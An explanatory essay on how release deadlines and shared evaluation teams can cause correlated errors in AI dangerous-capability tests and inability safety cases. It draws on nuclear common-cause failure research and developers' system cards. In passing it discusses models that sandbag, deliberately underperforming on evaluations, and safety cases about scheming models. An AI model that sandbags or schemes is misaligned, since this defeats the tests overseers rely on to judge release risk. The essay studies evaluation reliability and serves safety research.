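# Release pressure and shared evaluation teams as common causes of error in AI capability assessments

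## What an inability argument claims and who tests it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. If the model does badly on them, the company can argue that release is safe because the model could not do the harm even if someone wanted it to. This is an inability argument. It depends on several statements all being true, and often one team checks most of them while working towards one launch date. A tight schedule or a shared blind spot might therefore weaken the evidence for all of them at once, and the conclusion would deserve less confidence than the test results suggest.

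### Safety cases

An inability argument is one type of safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. A safety case has an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million, along with arguments and evidence that the system meets it, and a statement of the conditions under which those arguments and evidence apply. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise.

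Safety cases come from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following design rules for particular products. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative. Most practitioners think they work, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for this, and that some critics think safety cases give false assurance because a sound one is very hard to write and to review.

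*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds, illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby who cannot walk yet (inability), is locked up (control), or is honest (trustworthiness), or because a credible head of security vouches that it is safe (deference). An inability argument does not depend on controls or on the model being trustworthy, so if it holds, it holds even for a model that anyone can download and run without restrictions.

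Developers seldom write the argument out in full. Google DeepMind did so for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the document had informed the release decision or was a research exercise. More often, developers leave the argument unstated and publish test scores in a system card, the document in which they report a model's tests and their release decision. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they spell it out.

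The argument fails once a model gains the capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, so OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use. The argument is still used in other areas, but with a smaller margin. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic judged the same of Claude Opus 5, which it rated no riskier than Mythos 5 in this field. Testing errors matter most in close calls like these. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold.

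### The five subclaims

People who write safety cases divide a broad claim into narrower subclaims until each is specific enough to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) does this for cyberattacks. In one example, an attacker with some technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The attacker uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a water or energy supplier. The model counts as dangerous if it raises the attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", roughly someone with one to three years of professional experience.

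Clymer and colleagues list six statements that an argument of this sort needs. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list four assumptions for models that might covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The lists overlap heavily, and together with the cyber template they reduce to five subclaims:

1. The developer has identified the important routes to harm.
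2. The proxy tasks, which are safer and measurable tasks that stand in for the harmful one, are such that a model that fails them could not do the harm.
3. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, brought out the model's full ability.
4. The evaluators ran and graded the tests correctly.
5. The tested model represents the released one, with a margin for later improvement.

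**Routes to harm.** No developer can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ones. If the model cannot help the analyst with a basic attack, it probably cannot help anyone with a harder one. This works only if the developer's list of attacks includes the easiest ones. Our analyst might get further by having the model write tailored phishing emails to the water company's staff than by hunting for software flaws, and governments keep some attack methods secret. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for showing that such a list is complete.

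Barrett and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's published case. The case's premise was that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm from inside the company. In response, the reviewers cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. Access to a live system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the loss without any concealment.

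Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, because testing a model on a real water supplier would be reckless. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One group of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Each group needs a pass mark, ideally based on how well real analysts and apprentices do with only an internet search to help them.

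This subclaim can fail even when the exercises are hard and the scoring is fair. A model that cannot finish an exercise alone might still help a person complete it, which is one reason to run trials with human participants alongside the automated tests. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in these trials may not share a real attacker's motives or constraints, so the pass mark is partly a guess.

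One convincing demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one means ruling out every better way to elicit it. Evaluators try improved prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, act and try again) and fine-tuning (further training on worked examples). In the cyber case, a model with one attempt and no tools might miss a flaw that it would find with a debugger and fifty attempts.

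How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept less effort for unskilled attackers. In the most demanding cases, they want evaluators to keep revising prompts, tools and training until no accidental failures remain and further work brings little gain. Clymer and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning can fail to show a model's full ability, because the worked examples may be too few or may teach a method other than the one the model is best at. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Balesni and colleagues add that stronger elicitation usually takes more resources and much more time.

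**Running and grading.** Of the three groups of researchers, only Goemans and colleagues treat this as a separate subclaim. A capture-the-flag exercise is simple to grade, since the model either retrieves the string or does not, and a computer can check the answer. But a crashed practice server or a time limit that is too short also produces a score of zero. Somebody has to read the records of individual runs to tell these faults from real inability, and the template calls for independent reviews or second analyses for this purpose.

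Evaluators test one version of a model at a particular time. The company may train it further before launch, and users may later build better scaffolding for it than the evaluators had. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, after which the developer must write a new one. The safety margin is the gap between what the model showed in testing and the level the developer judged dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the task. If the model can spot a flaw only when told which file to look in, it still lacks some of the ability needed for an unaided attack.

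Such margins tend to shrink. Barrett and colleagues observe that developers are trying to build many of the underlying abilities that would invalidate their own safety cases, because those abilities also make products useful.

All five subclaims have to hold for the argument to work. Suppose the routes, exercises, grading and margin were all sound, but the evaluators never gave the model a debugger. The low scores would then reflect the model's performance without a tool it could have used, so the argument would no longer be a reason to think the model is harmless, even if it is. A wide safety margin makes this less of a problem, since a small shortfall in elicitation matters little when the model is far below the threshold.

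Small doubts about individual subclaims add up quickly. For example, if each of the five subclaims has a 95% chance of being true, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Nobody can supply the real figures, and Balesni and colleagues, who also break risk down into probabilities, expect any numbers produced with current methods to be badly calibrated.

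### Evaluators, reviewers and executives

Three groups inside a developer do this work. An evaluation team builds the proxy tasks, elicits the model's abilities, runs the tests and reports the scores. Internal reviewers check the reasoning and the evidence. Senior executives, sometimes with the board, decide whether to release. Buhl and colleagues recommend a similar division, with separate parts of the company writing the safety case, reviewing it and stress-testing it. The scores weigh heavily in the release decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds and compare evaluation results against them.

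The groups overlap more than an organisation chart would suggest. In Clymer and colleagues' standard form of the argument, a single red team (people who play the attacker) identifies the strategies for causing harm and designs the proxy tasks. The same team can also do the tasks to produce the worked examples for fine-tuning. The first three subclaims then depend on the same team, and anything it fails to think of is missing from all three.

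Reviewers are supposed to catch errors in an inability argument, but Buhl and colleagues describe a tradeoff in choosing them. An ethics board is fairly independent but has less time and less hands-on experience with the models than an internal safety team, which is closer to the people whose work it checks. Executives may not know the system closely, and they depend on what the other two groups tell them. Thorough review is also slow. Barrett and colleagues had six people review Google DeepMind's published case for about a day a week over three months.

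### Common causes and cascades

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, defines common cause failures as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, all resulting from a single cause. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports them in virtually every complex technology that relies on backups. The cause can be as ordinary as bad calibration or poor maintenance, two of the examples in the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*.

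A traveller with an early flight sets alarms on a clock radio, an oven timer and a smart speaker. None of them is faulty, and any one would be enough if the others broke. But all three run on mains electricity, so an overnight power cut is a common cause that silences them all.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. The alarm does not ring, so the traveller misses the train and therefore the flight. Primatech's *Understanding Dependent Failures in Process Safety*, a note from a safety consultancy, treats both as dependent failures, in which the chance of one part failing depends on either another part's failure or a shared cause.

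Inability arguments can suffer from both cascading and common-cause errors. In a cascade, one error leads to the next. If the red team overlooks phishing, nobody designs a proxy task for it, so nobody elicits or grades the model's skill at it. A reviewer who catches the first omission can prevent the rest. A launch date is a common cause if it cuts short both the search for routes to harm and the elicitation. A reviewer who then finds a missing route has still not corrected the inadequate elicitation.

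Errors that occur together make the whole argument less likely to fail than unrelated errors of the same probability. If the five subclaims each had a 95% chance of being true and could only fail all at once, the whole argument would hold 95% of the time, compared with 77% for unrelated errors. A common cause does harm by lowering each subclaim's chance of being true below the 95% that its testers believe in, and by affecting the people who should notice the errors. The IEC adds to its definition that common causes make redundancy less effective. An extra reviewer who is as short of time as the evaluators adds less protection, just as an extra alarm does if it shares an electricity supply with the others.

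When errors share a cause, finding one is also a reason to suspect others. If a bug in the grading software got through because nobody had time to check, it is a reason to doubt everything else the team did that week, including the elicitation. The bug would be no evidence about the quality of the elicitation if the errors were unrelated.

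## The case that release pressure and a single team weaken every subclaim together

Each of the five subclaims takes time to check, and often the same few people check most of them, so errors in different subclaims may have common causes. If a launch date leaves evaluators two weeks for work that needs six, they can do one part properly only by taking time from the others. And if they share a mistaken idea about what the model can do, even the full six weeks may not correct it.

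### What a short testing window does

A team can easily cut short its search for routes to harm, because an incomplete list looks just like a complete one. Balesni and colleagues recommend putting substantial resources into the search, involving a varied group of experts, and updating the results as new research comes out. A team with only two weeks is more likely to start from the list it used for the previous model. For the attack on the water company, that list might omit phishing because it was drawn up when models wrote clumsy emails.

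Proxy tasks are slow to build as well. According to Balesni and colleagues, realistic ones are especially hard to build when they involve people, large systems or long stretches of work, as many real attacks do. Under pressure, evaluators will tend to reuse the tasks they already have. Those tasks may not test the abilities the new model has gained, and a poor score on one ability does not reliably predict a poor score on a related one.

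The best evidence concerns elicitation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, at four levels of reasoning effort. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 71% at the lowest level to 79%, 81% and then 86% as effort increased. The smaller model didn't change, so better scaffolds alone removed about half of its errors. The study varied an AI model's reasoning rather than staff time, so its figures don't measure the effect of losing a week of staff time. The first increase in effort brought the largest gain, which suggests that a short evaluation window does the most damage when it leaves almost no time for elicitation.

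*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did. A hurried test of a new model could therefore produce lower scores than a careful test of its predecessor.

Developers can fall short on elicitation even when they take it seriously. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's gpt-oss model to bring out its most harmful abilities. They concluded that releasing it added little risk, but listed reasons they might have missed its full ability. One was that experts have to select the training data carefully, which limited its size and variety. They also lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model they compared it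 with. The researchers did not blame a deadline for either problem, but a deadline would make both worse.

Checking the scores can take longer than running the tests. If the cyber evaluation has 100 exercises and the model gets 50 attempts at each, there are 5,000 records to read. At three minutes per record, that is 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. A team with two weeks will read a sample or trust the scores, so it may miss zeros caused by crashed practice servers.

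Finally, if training continues until a few days before launch, evaluators who need results by then have to start on an earlier version and may have no time to repeat the tests on the final one. They may also have to skip a check on sandbagging because it requires testing several models. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability, so that an unexpected drop or plateau in dangerous abilities stands out.

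Of these five effects, only the one on elicitation is supported here by experiments. The other four rest on researchers' accounts of how slow the work is, and on the inference that people with less time will do less of it.

### What a single team does

More time helps a team finish what it knows it should do, but it helps less with things that nobody on the team thinks of. Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument includes the claim that the red team is good enough, compared with real attackers, at finding ways to cause harm. They expect this claim to be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any given task.

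Suppose the evaluators believe, from experience with older models, that a model loses track of what it is doing after about an hour. They leave out attacks that take days, and they build exercises that a capable model could finish within an hour. Their scaffold has no way to store notes between sessions. When a run stops at the time limit, they conclude that the model was stuck. They also expect little improvement from scaffolding that users build later, so they settle for a narrow safety margin. This one outdated belief weakens all five subclaims, even without release pressure.

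Shared tools can also spread an error. If every evaluation runs on one scaffold that cuts off long error messages, the model may do worse on both cyber and biology tasks. Worked examples for fine-tuning also reflect the habits of the team that writes them, and a second team might write different ones. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If the examples contain only derivations, fine-tuning will make the model less likely to try a simulation, even if that is its best method.

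In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems, so they want critics whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

The team may also answer to one manager, who may decide how many attacks to consider, when elicitation has gone far enough, whether an odd result deserves another look and which version to test. These are judgement calls, and if the manager's standing depends on the launch, all of them could lean towards launching even if the manager is honest.

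Investigators looked at incentives of this sort at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where a 2002 inspection revealed that leaking boric acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the reactor vessel's head, in places leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) describes warning signs in different parts of the plant that nobody had connected, such as clogged air filters and deposits that workers could not fully clean off the head. The plant's investigators noted that a bonus scheme rewarded production more than safety at senior levels. They listed this among ten related observations and did not count it as a root cause, so the case is only modest evidence about the effect of pay.

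### Which way the errors point

Most of the errors above make the model look less capable than it is, so they don't partly cancel out as random errors would. A weak scaffold, a crashed server, a short time limit and an early version of the model all tend to lower the score. If the assessment omits a route to harm, the score doesn't change, but that danger goes untested.

Some errors do make a model look more capable:

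- The model may have seen the solutions to reused exercises during training.
- It may get the hidden string through a fault in the practice system that no real target would have, and a careless grader may count this as a success.
- The exercises may be easier than the attack they stand in for.
- The team may test an early version that answers every request, while the released version refuses more or has lost some ability in further training.

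Time pressure makes several of these more likely too, so a rushed evaluation can overstate a danger. But the team probably checks a surprisingly high score more carefully than a low one. The high score threatens the launch, so everyone has a reason to look for leaked solutions or lenient grading, while a low score fits the schedule. If so, most of the errors left at the release decision will understate the model's ability. This is an inference from the incentives, and testing it would require counting evaluation errors in each direction.

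### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one evaluation in four is rushed. Each subclaim has a 98% chance of being true in an unrushed evaluation and an 80% chance in a rushed one. Within each group the errors are unrelated, so rushing makes every subclaim less reliable but no error causes another.

All five subclaims are then true in 90% of unrushed evaluations (0.98^5) and 33% of rushed ones (0.80^5). Overall, all five are true in about 76% of evaluations (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.33).

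The correlation between the errors raises this figure, as it did in the earlier example with 95% subclaims. Across rushed and unrushed evaluations together, each subclaim is true 93.5% of the time. If the five subclaims were independent, all of them would be true only 71% of the time (0.935^5).

In 1,000 evaluations with these probabilities, we would expect 325 false subclaims, 250 of them in the 250 rushed evaluations. Many of those 250 errors occur in an argument that already contains another error, so 760 evaluations have no errors. If the same 325 errors were distributed at random across all the evaluations, only about 715 would have none.

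| False subclaims in one evaluation | Errors linked by the rush | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| One | 17.2% | 24.8% |
| Two | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Three or more | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Release pressure also leads to overconfidence. Evaluators who assume they had enough time will put the chance that the argument holds, meaning that every subclaim is true, at 90%. An outsider who does not know whether they were rushed should put it at 76%, and one who learns that they were should put it at 33%. The test scores might look the same whether or not the evaluators were rushed.

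The second is that errors cluster. Suppose a reviewer finds a grading error and the team corrects it. Only 25% of all evaluations are rushed, but 77% of those with a grading error are, so this one was probably rushed and is more likely to contain other errors. The chance that the other four subclaims are all true is 53%. If errors were independent, it would be 76% (0.935^4, which matches the earlier 76% only by coincidence).

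Clustered errors are also harder for a safety margin to cover. A margin wide enough for one modest shortfall in elicitation may not cover weak elicitation, faulty grading and an outdated version together. Three or more errors are about six times as common when errors are linked as when they are unrelated.

The results depend heavily on the invented inputs. If rushed subclaims were true 95% of the time instead of 80%, the overall figure would be 87%, and the rush would hardly matter. With the original numbers, halving the share of rushed evaluations would raise the overall figure from 76% to 83%. Making every unrushed evaluation perfect would have the same effect.

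Real figures would be hard to get. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues applied two methods for combining probabilities to a small, seven-component part of a cyber inability argument. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, and they doubted that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events. They treated the components as independent and cautioned that the result applied to that structure. The worked example suggests a further difficulty, because 99.3% would have to be the average across rushed and unrushed work, and evaluators may not know which kind they are doing.

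### What nuclear safety researchers have measured

Nuclear engineers have tried for decades to quantify shared causes of failure. Their probabilistic safety assessments estimate the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the separate failures that could lead to it. The simplest tool for shared causes is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group of components. The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a beta factor of 0.1 as a cautious first guess when analysts are deciding which components to study in detail.

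For example, suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If their failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. With a beta factor of 0.1, both fail about once in 1,000, so the backup cuts the risk of losing cooling about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But if the reactor needed both pumps, the shared cause would slightly reduce that risk, from 1.99% to 1.89%.

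An inability argument needs all five subclaims to hold, much as the reactor needs both pumps, while a reviewer is a backup, like the spare pump. Nuclear engineers worry that a common cause will disable a backup along with the main pump, so their concern applies more directly to reviewers than to the subclaims.

The beta factor is also hard to borrow because the IAEA manual generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure. A list of attacks, a scaffold and a grading script are about as diverse as components can be, so the case for a common cause among the subclaims needs evidence that one organisation can produce faults in dissimilar things.

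In one event that Ghosh and Apostolakis describe, for example, there was strong evidence that a single weakness in how a plant set its priorities led to the main hardware failures in two quite different systems, a start-up boiler and a steam valve. They note that safety assessments typically leave such links out.

A closer parallel to release pressure is an accident at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary in April 2003. Paks had a new system for cleaning fuel in a pool outside the reactor, and the schedule allowed only a few months to design, build, install and test it. The cooling pump was too small, and deposits could partly block the outlet. The system had no effective alarm, and its operating instructions were inadequate. The safety analysis showed that the water could boil nine minutes after cooling was lost, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had challenged the design. The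 water boiled, and 30 fuel elements suffered severe damage. The investigators concluded that a sense of urgency had made the safety assessment and design review less rigorous. They also found weaknesses in reporting and communication, so urgency was one cause among several.

Ghosh and Apostolakis also summarise a study of 48 events at American plants. Human error was a root cause of 37 of them, which contained 270 errors, or about seven each. This is weak evidence for the clustering in the worked example, although it looks similar. Plants have several layers of protection, so an event serious enough to study usually needs several errors to coincide, whether or not they share a cause.

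Two research groups tried to include organisational factors in the calculations. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) recalculated the probability of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that can cause an accident, to account for the organisation's influence on those failures. The model assigns each pair of failures a correlation based on what they have in common. On one of its scales, two human actions of different kinds get 0.5, while two unlike hardware faults get 0.01. In a preliminary case study, the estimated frequency of reactor core damage doubled. This increase was calculated from assigned correlations and experts' weights, and was not observed in a plant.

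The second approach, the omega factor, comes from Ali Mosleh and colleagues. It splits a component's failure rate into a part inherent to the component and a part due to the organisation. According to Ghosh and Apostolakis, its developers examined ten years of reports from several plants on containment spray pumps, which help to cool and depressurise the building around a reactor. They attributed 75% of the events to organisational factors such as weak procedures or training. That figure measures how often investigators found an organisational cause, not how much more often the pumps failed under a poor organisation than under a good one.

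Other counts are much lower. The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange pools reports from countries that operate about half of the world's reactor units. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts searched about 2,000 events for signs of a poor safety culture and selected 142, or about 7%. Poor work planning was the most common weakness. Much of the gap between 75% and 7% is probably due to definitions, since the first figure includes any weak procedure and the second includes only events with signs of a poor safety culture.

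The same database supports the worry about a single team. When a common cause disabled every component in a group, the main cause was human action in design or operation rather than faulty manufacturing. Chatri and colleagues note that staff use one procedure for all the components in a group and that the same people often carry it out, so they suggest varying the people as a defence. But these are mostly groups of identical parts. Of 2,197 events, only nine involved different types of component. The project began collecting such events only recently, so nine may be far too low, but the evidence is still thinnest for links between different types of component, which matter most here.

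Attempts to turn organisational factors into reliable probabilities have not gone well. *Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic safety assessment of nuclear power plants* (Galán, Mosleh and Izquierdo, 2007) found important limitations in how users of the omega factor obtained their numbers, whether from experts or data. Ghosh and Apostolakis reported no consensus on the right method and doubted whether one could succeed. *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence, 2020) still called these factors "elusive and latent".

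Nuclear research makes it credible that one organisation can cause several different kinds of failure, and that haste can be part of the reason. It offers no number that applies to AI evaluations, and extending its findings from pumps and valves to threat lists and scaffolds is an inference. AI developers would also find it harder to collect failure data, because a failed pump leaves a record at the plant, whereas a developer may never find out that an inability argument was wrong if nobody uses the model to attack a water company.

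## The developers' case that short in-house testing can be enough

The argument so far assumes that evaluators first see a model a few weeks before launch. AI developers reply that they test it throughout training, so the last few weeks are only a final check. They add that their own staff can examine a model more closely than outsiders can, that a wide safety margin makes small errors harmless, and that a separate internal team criticises the findings.

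### The reply

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, as they train it. If evaluators have tested several snapshots, they will have built the proxy tasks, repaired the practice servers and tried different scaffolds before the final version arrives. Two weeks may then be enough to rerun the tests and investigate any unexpected results.

OpenAI (2024) described working this way on GPT-4o, and it has defended its tests of that model against reports that it rushed them. More than 70 outside experts helped look for risks, and the company turned weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into tests for later ones. It also promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches", so it evidently did not think early testing could fully replace time for testing just before launch.

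Early testing gave a useful warning in August 2026. Nearly four weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It based this on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, then tightened security around its internal use of the model. If it had started testing two weeks before launch, it would probably have had to delay the release or rush those protections.

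Unlike most outsiders, insiders can also fine-tune a model and test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals can easily hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the practical know-how that biologists pick up in the lab. Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%, but it had declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between those figures, and a tester who overlooked the refusals could have concluded that Astra was safely below the experts.

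OpenAI's security staff also had Astra attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as sub-agents. After 29 hours, it produced a working exploit against a build that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The comparison is rough because the targets and set-ups differed, but it fits the claim that insiders can get more out of a model. It also shows that short tests can miss capabilities, since Astra would have failed under a one-day limit.

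At least one critic accepts the argument from safety margins. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, criticised how OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o but did not think that rushing the tests of the final version was necessarily a serious problem. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer need not test the final version if it has tested a recent one and left a large enough safety margin. The complaint was that OpenAI's policy, as Stein-Perlman read it, relied on testing the final model, whereas Anthropic's relied on a safety margin.

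This concession matters because an unhurried test of a nearly finished model may well be better than a hurried test of the finished one. How much better depends on how the developer changes the model after the test. A little more of the same training probably changes few dangerous abilities, but the last rounds of fine-tuning can teach a model to use tools or work for longer without help.

Developers also point to their internal critics. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviews the capability reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board oversees them. Internal reviewers can see confidential results and ask for another run the same afternoon, which is hard for outsiders. But they work for the same company as the testers and towards the same launch.

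### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows all four parts of this reply in practice. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of two danger thresholds. The first was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher, which might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of assessing risk could not keep pace.

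Anthropic tested several snapshots with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some did better on biology and others on cyber or autonomous work, so Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot achieved.

Taking the highest of several scores protects well against many errors that make a model look weak. A refusal, a crash or an unlucky snapshot lowers one score without lowering the highest. Anthropic ran each of its AI-research evaluations 30 times and reported the best result for most of them. It found grading failures and other faults in its test software, but judged that they did not change the overall picture, partly because it had used the highest scores.

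Taking the best score across snapshots doesn't correct an error that affects every run. If one run in five crashes at random, the chance that all 30 crash is practically zero, but a wrong server setting can make all 30 fail. Similarly, if every snapshot is tested with a scaffold that lacks a debugger, the best score doesn't show what the model could do with one.

Trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot and used automated tests to check that it was about as capable as the released model. Stein-Perlman was willing to accept this arrangement. In one trial, participants used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for making a difficult virus. The protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures, far above Anthropic's threshold for concern of 1.8.

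Participants in that trial had three days, whereas those in the equivalent trial of the previous model, Opus 4.5, had four days and made only 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap, so the trial cannot show whether the newer model was really less helpful. But an extra day would probably not have cut the failures from 6.6 to 1.8, so this flaw only slightly weakens the conclusion.

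Even so, Anthropic found the overall judgement on biology less clear than it would have liked. The model did so well on the automated tests that they were no longer informative. Anthropic also had a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and which abilities they would need, partly because it could not access restricted information. A wide margin on one proxy task does not address routes to harm that the developer has not identified.

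Separate biology, cyber and "Takeoff Intel" teams evaluated the model and wrote up their findings. The Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised the report, and commented again on the final version. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, made the decision with the chief executive. Dividing the work this way makes it less likely that one person's mistaken belief will affect every subclaim, although all the teams still share the same launch date.

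### Where the margin had nearly gone

The judgement on AI research was much closer. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the danger. It scored 0.6124 on one set of research tasks, just over the threshold of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had already passed with 0.604. It remained below the threshold on some other tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex cases and the threshold was 90%. But Anthropic no longer considered most of these tests useful for ruling out the danger, so it relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

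The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 would, more likely than not, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five who gave the more optimistic answers had answered other questions in ways that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. When Anthropic contacted all five, each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. The final count of people who thought the model could meet the threshold was 0 out of 16.

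Anthropic had good reason to question inconsistent answers, but it describes following up only with the five who said yes. Some of the eleven who said no may have misunderstood the threshold too. The previous section suggested that evaluators check worrying results more carefully than reassuring ones, and this looks like an example. Release pressure doesn't obviously explain it, though, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a report, which it had already decided to write, on the risks of the model sabotaging its work.

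The choice of participants may also have affected the result. Earlier surveys had focused on the model's heaviest users, but this one included people from general research and infrastructure because Anthropic thought heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic conceded that people without much experience of a model are less able to judge it. The participants' estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so a different 16 people could easily have produced a different result.

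Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence for the conclusion than the survey because they are more direct, but they cannot show how the model would have done with better tools.

One test suggests that a model's scaffold, the software around it, greatly affects how capable it appears. Evaluators asked the model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The model therefore appeared to do about a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week with the experimental one.

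Both sides can cite this result. Anthropic's own staff built the better scaffold, tried it before release and published the score, which is consistent with the developers' case. But they could not know what a third scaffold would achieve, and Anthropic admitted that the margin to the threshold was now "unclear". Its staff were also so short of time that they used Opus 4.6 to help debug the model's own tests.

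Time constraints do less harm when a test shows that a model is capable. Anthropic left out three of the 40 exercises in a public cyber benchmark, partly for lack of time, but the model solved every other exercise it tried within 30 attempts. Three more results would not have changed the conclusion that the model was good at such exercises.

### Why a narrow margin needs better tests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when its ability reaches 100 on some scale, and that a careful evaluation brings out 90% of its ability and a hurried one 60%.

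| Score in testing | True ability if the test was careful | True ability if the test was hurried |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 83 |
| 80 | 89 | 133 |

A model that scores 50 is safe either way, so rushing the test doesn't change the decision. But for a model that scores 80, whether the conclusion is right depends on the quality of the test.

Several small errors with a common cause can combine into a large one. If a tight schedule leads to weak elicitation, careless grading and an outdated snapshot, and each hides 10% of the model's ability, the test measures only about 73% of it (0.9^3). A score of 80 then corresponds to a true ability of about 110. A team that allowed for only one of these errors would estimate it at 89 and approve the release.

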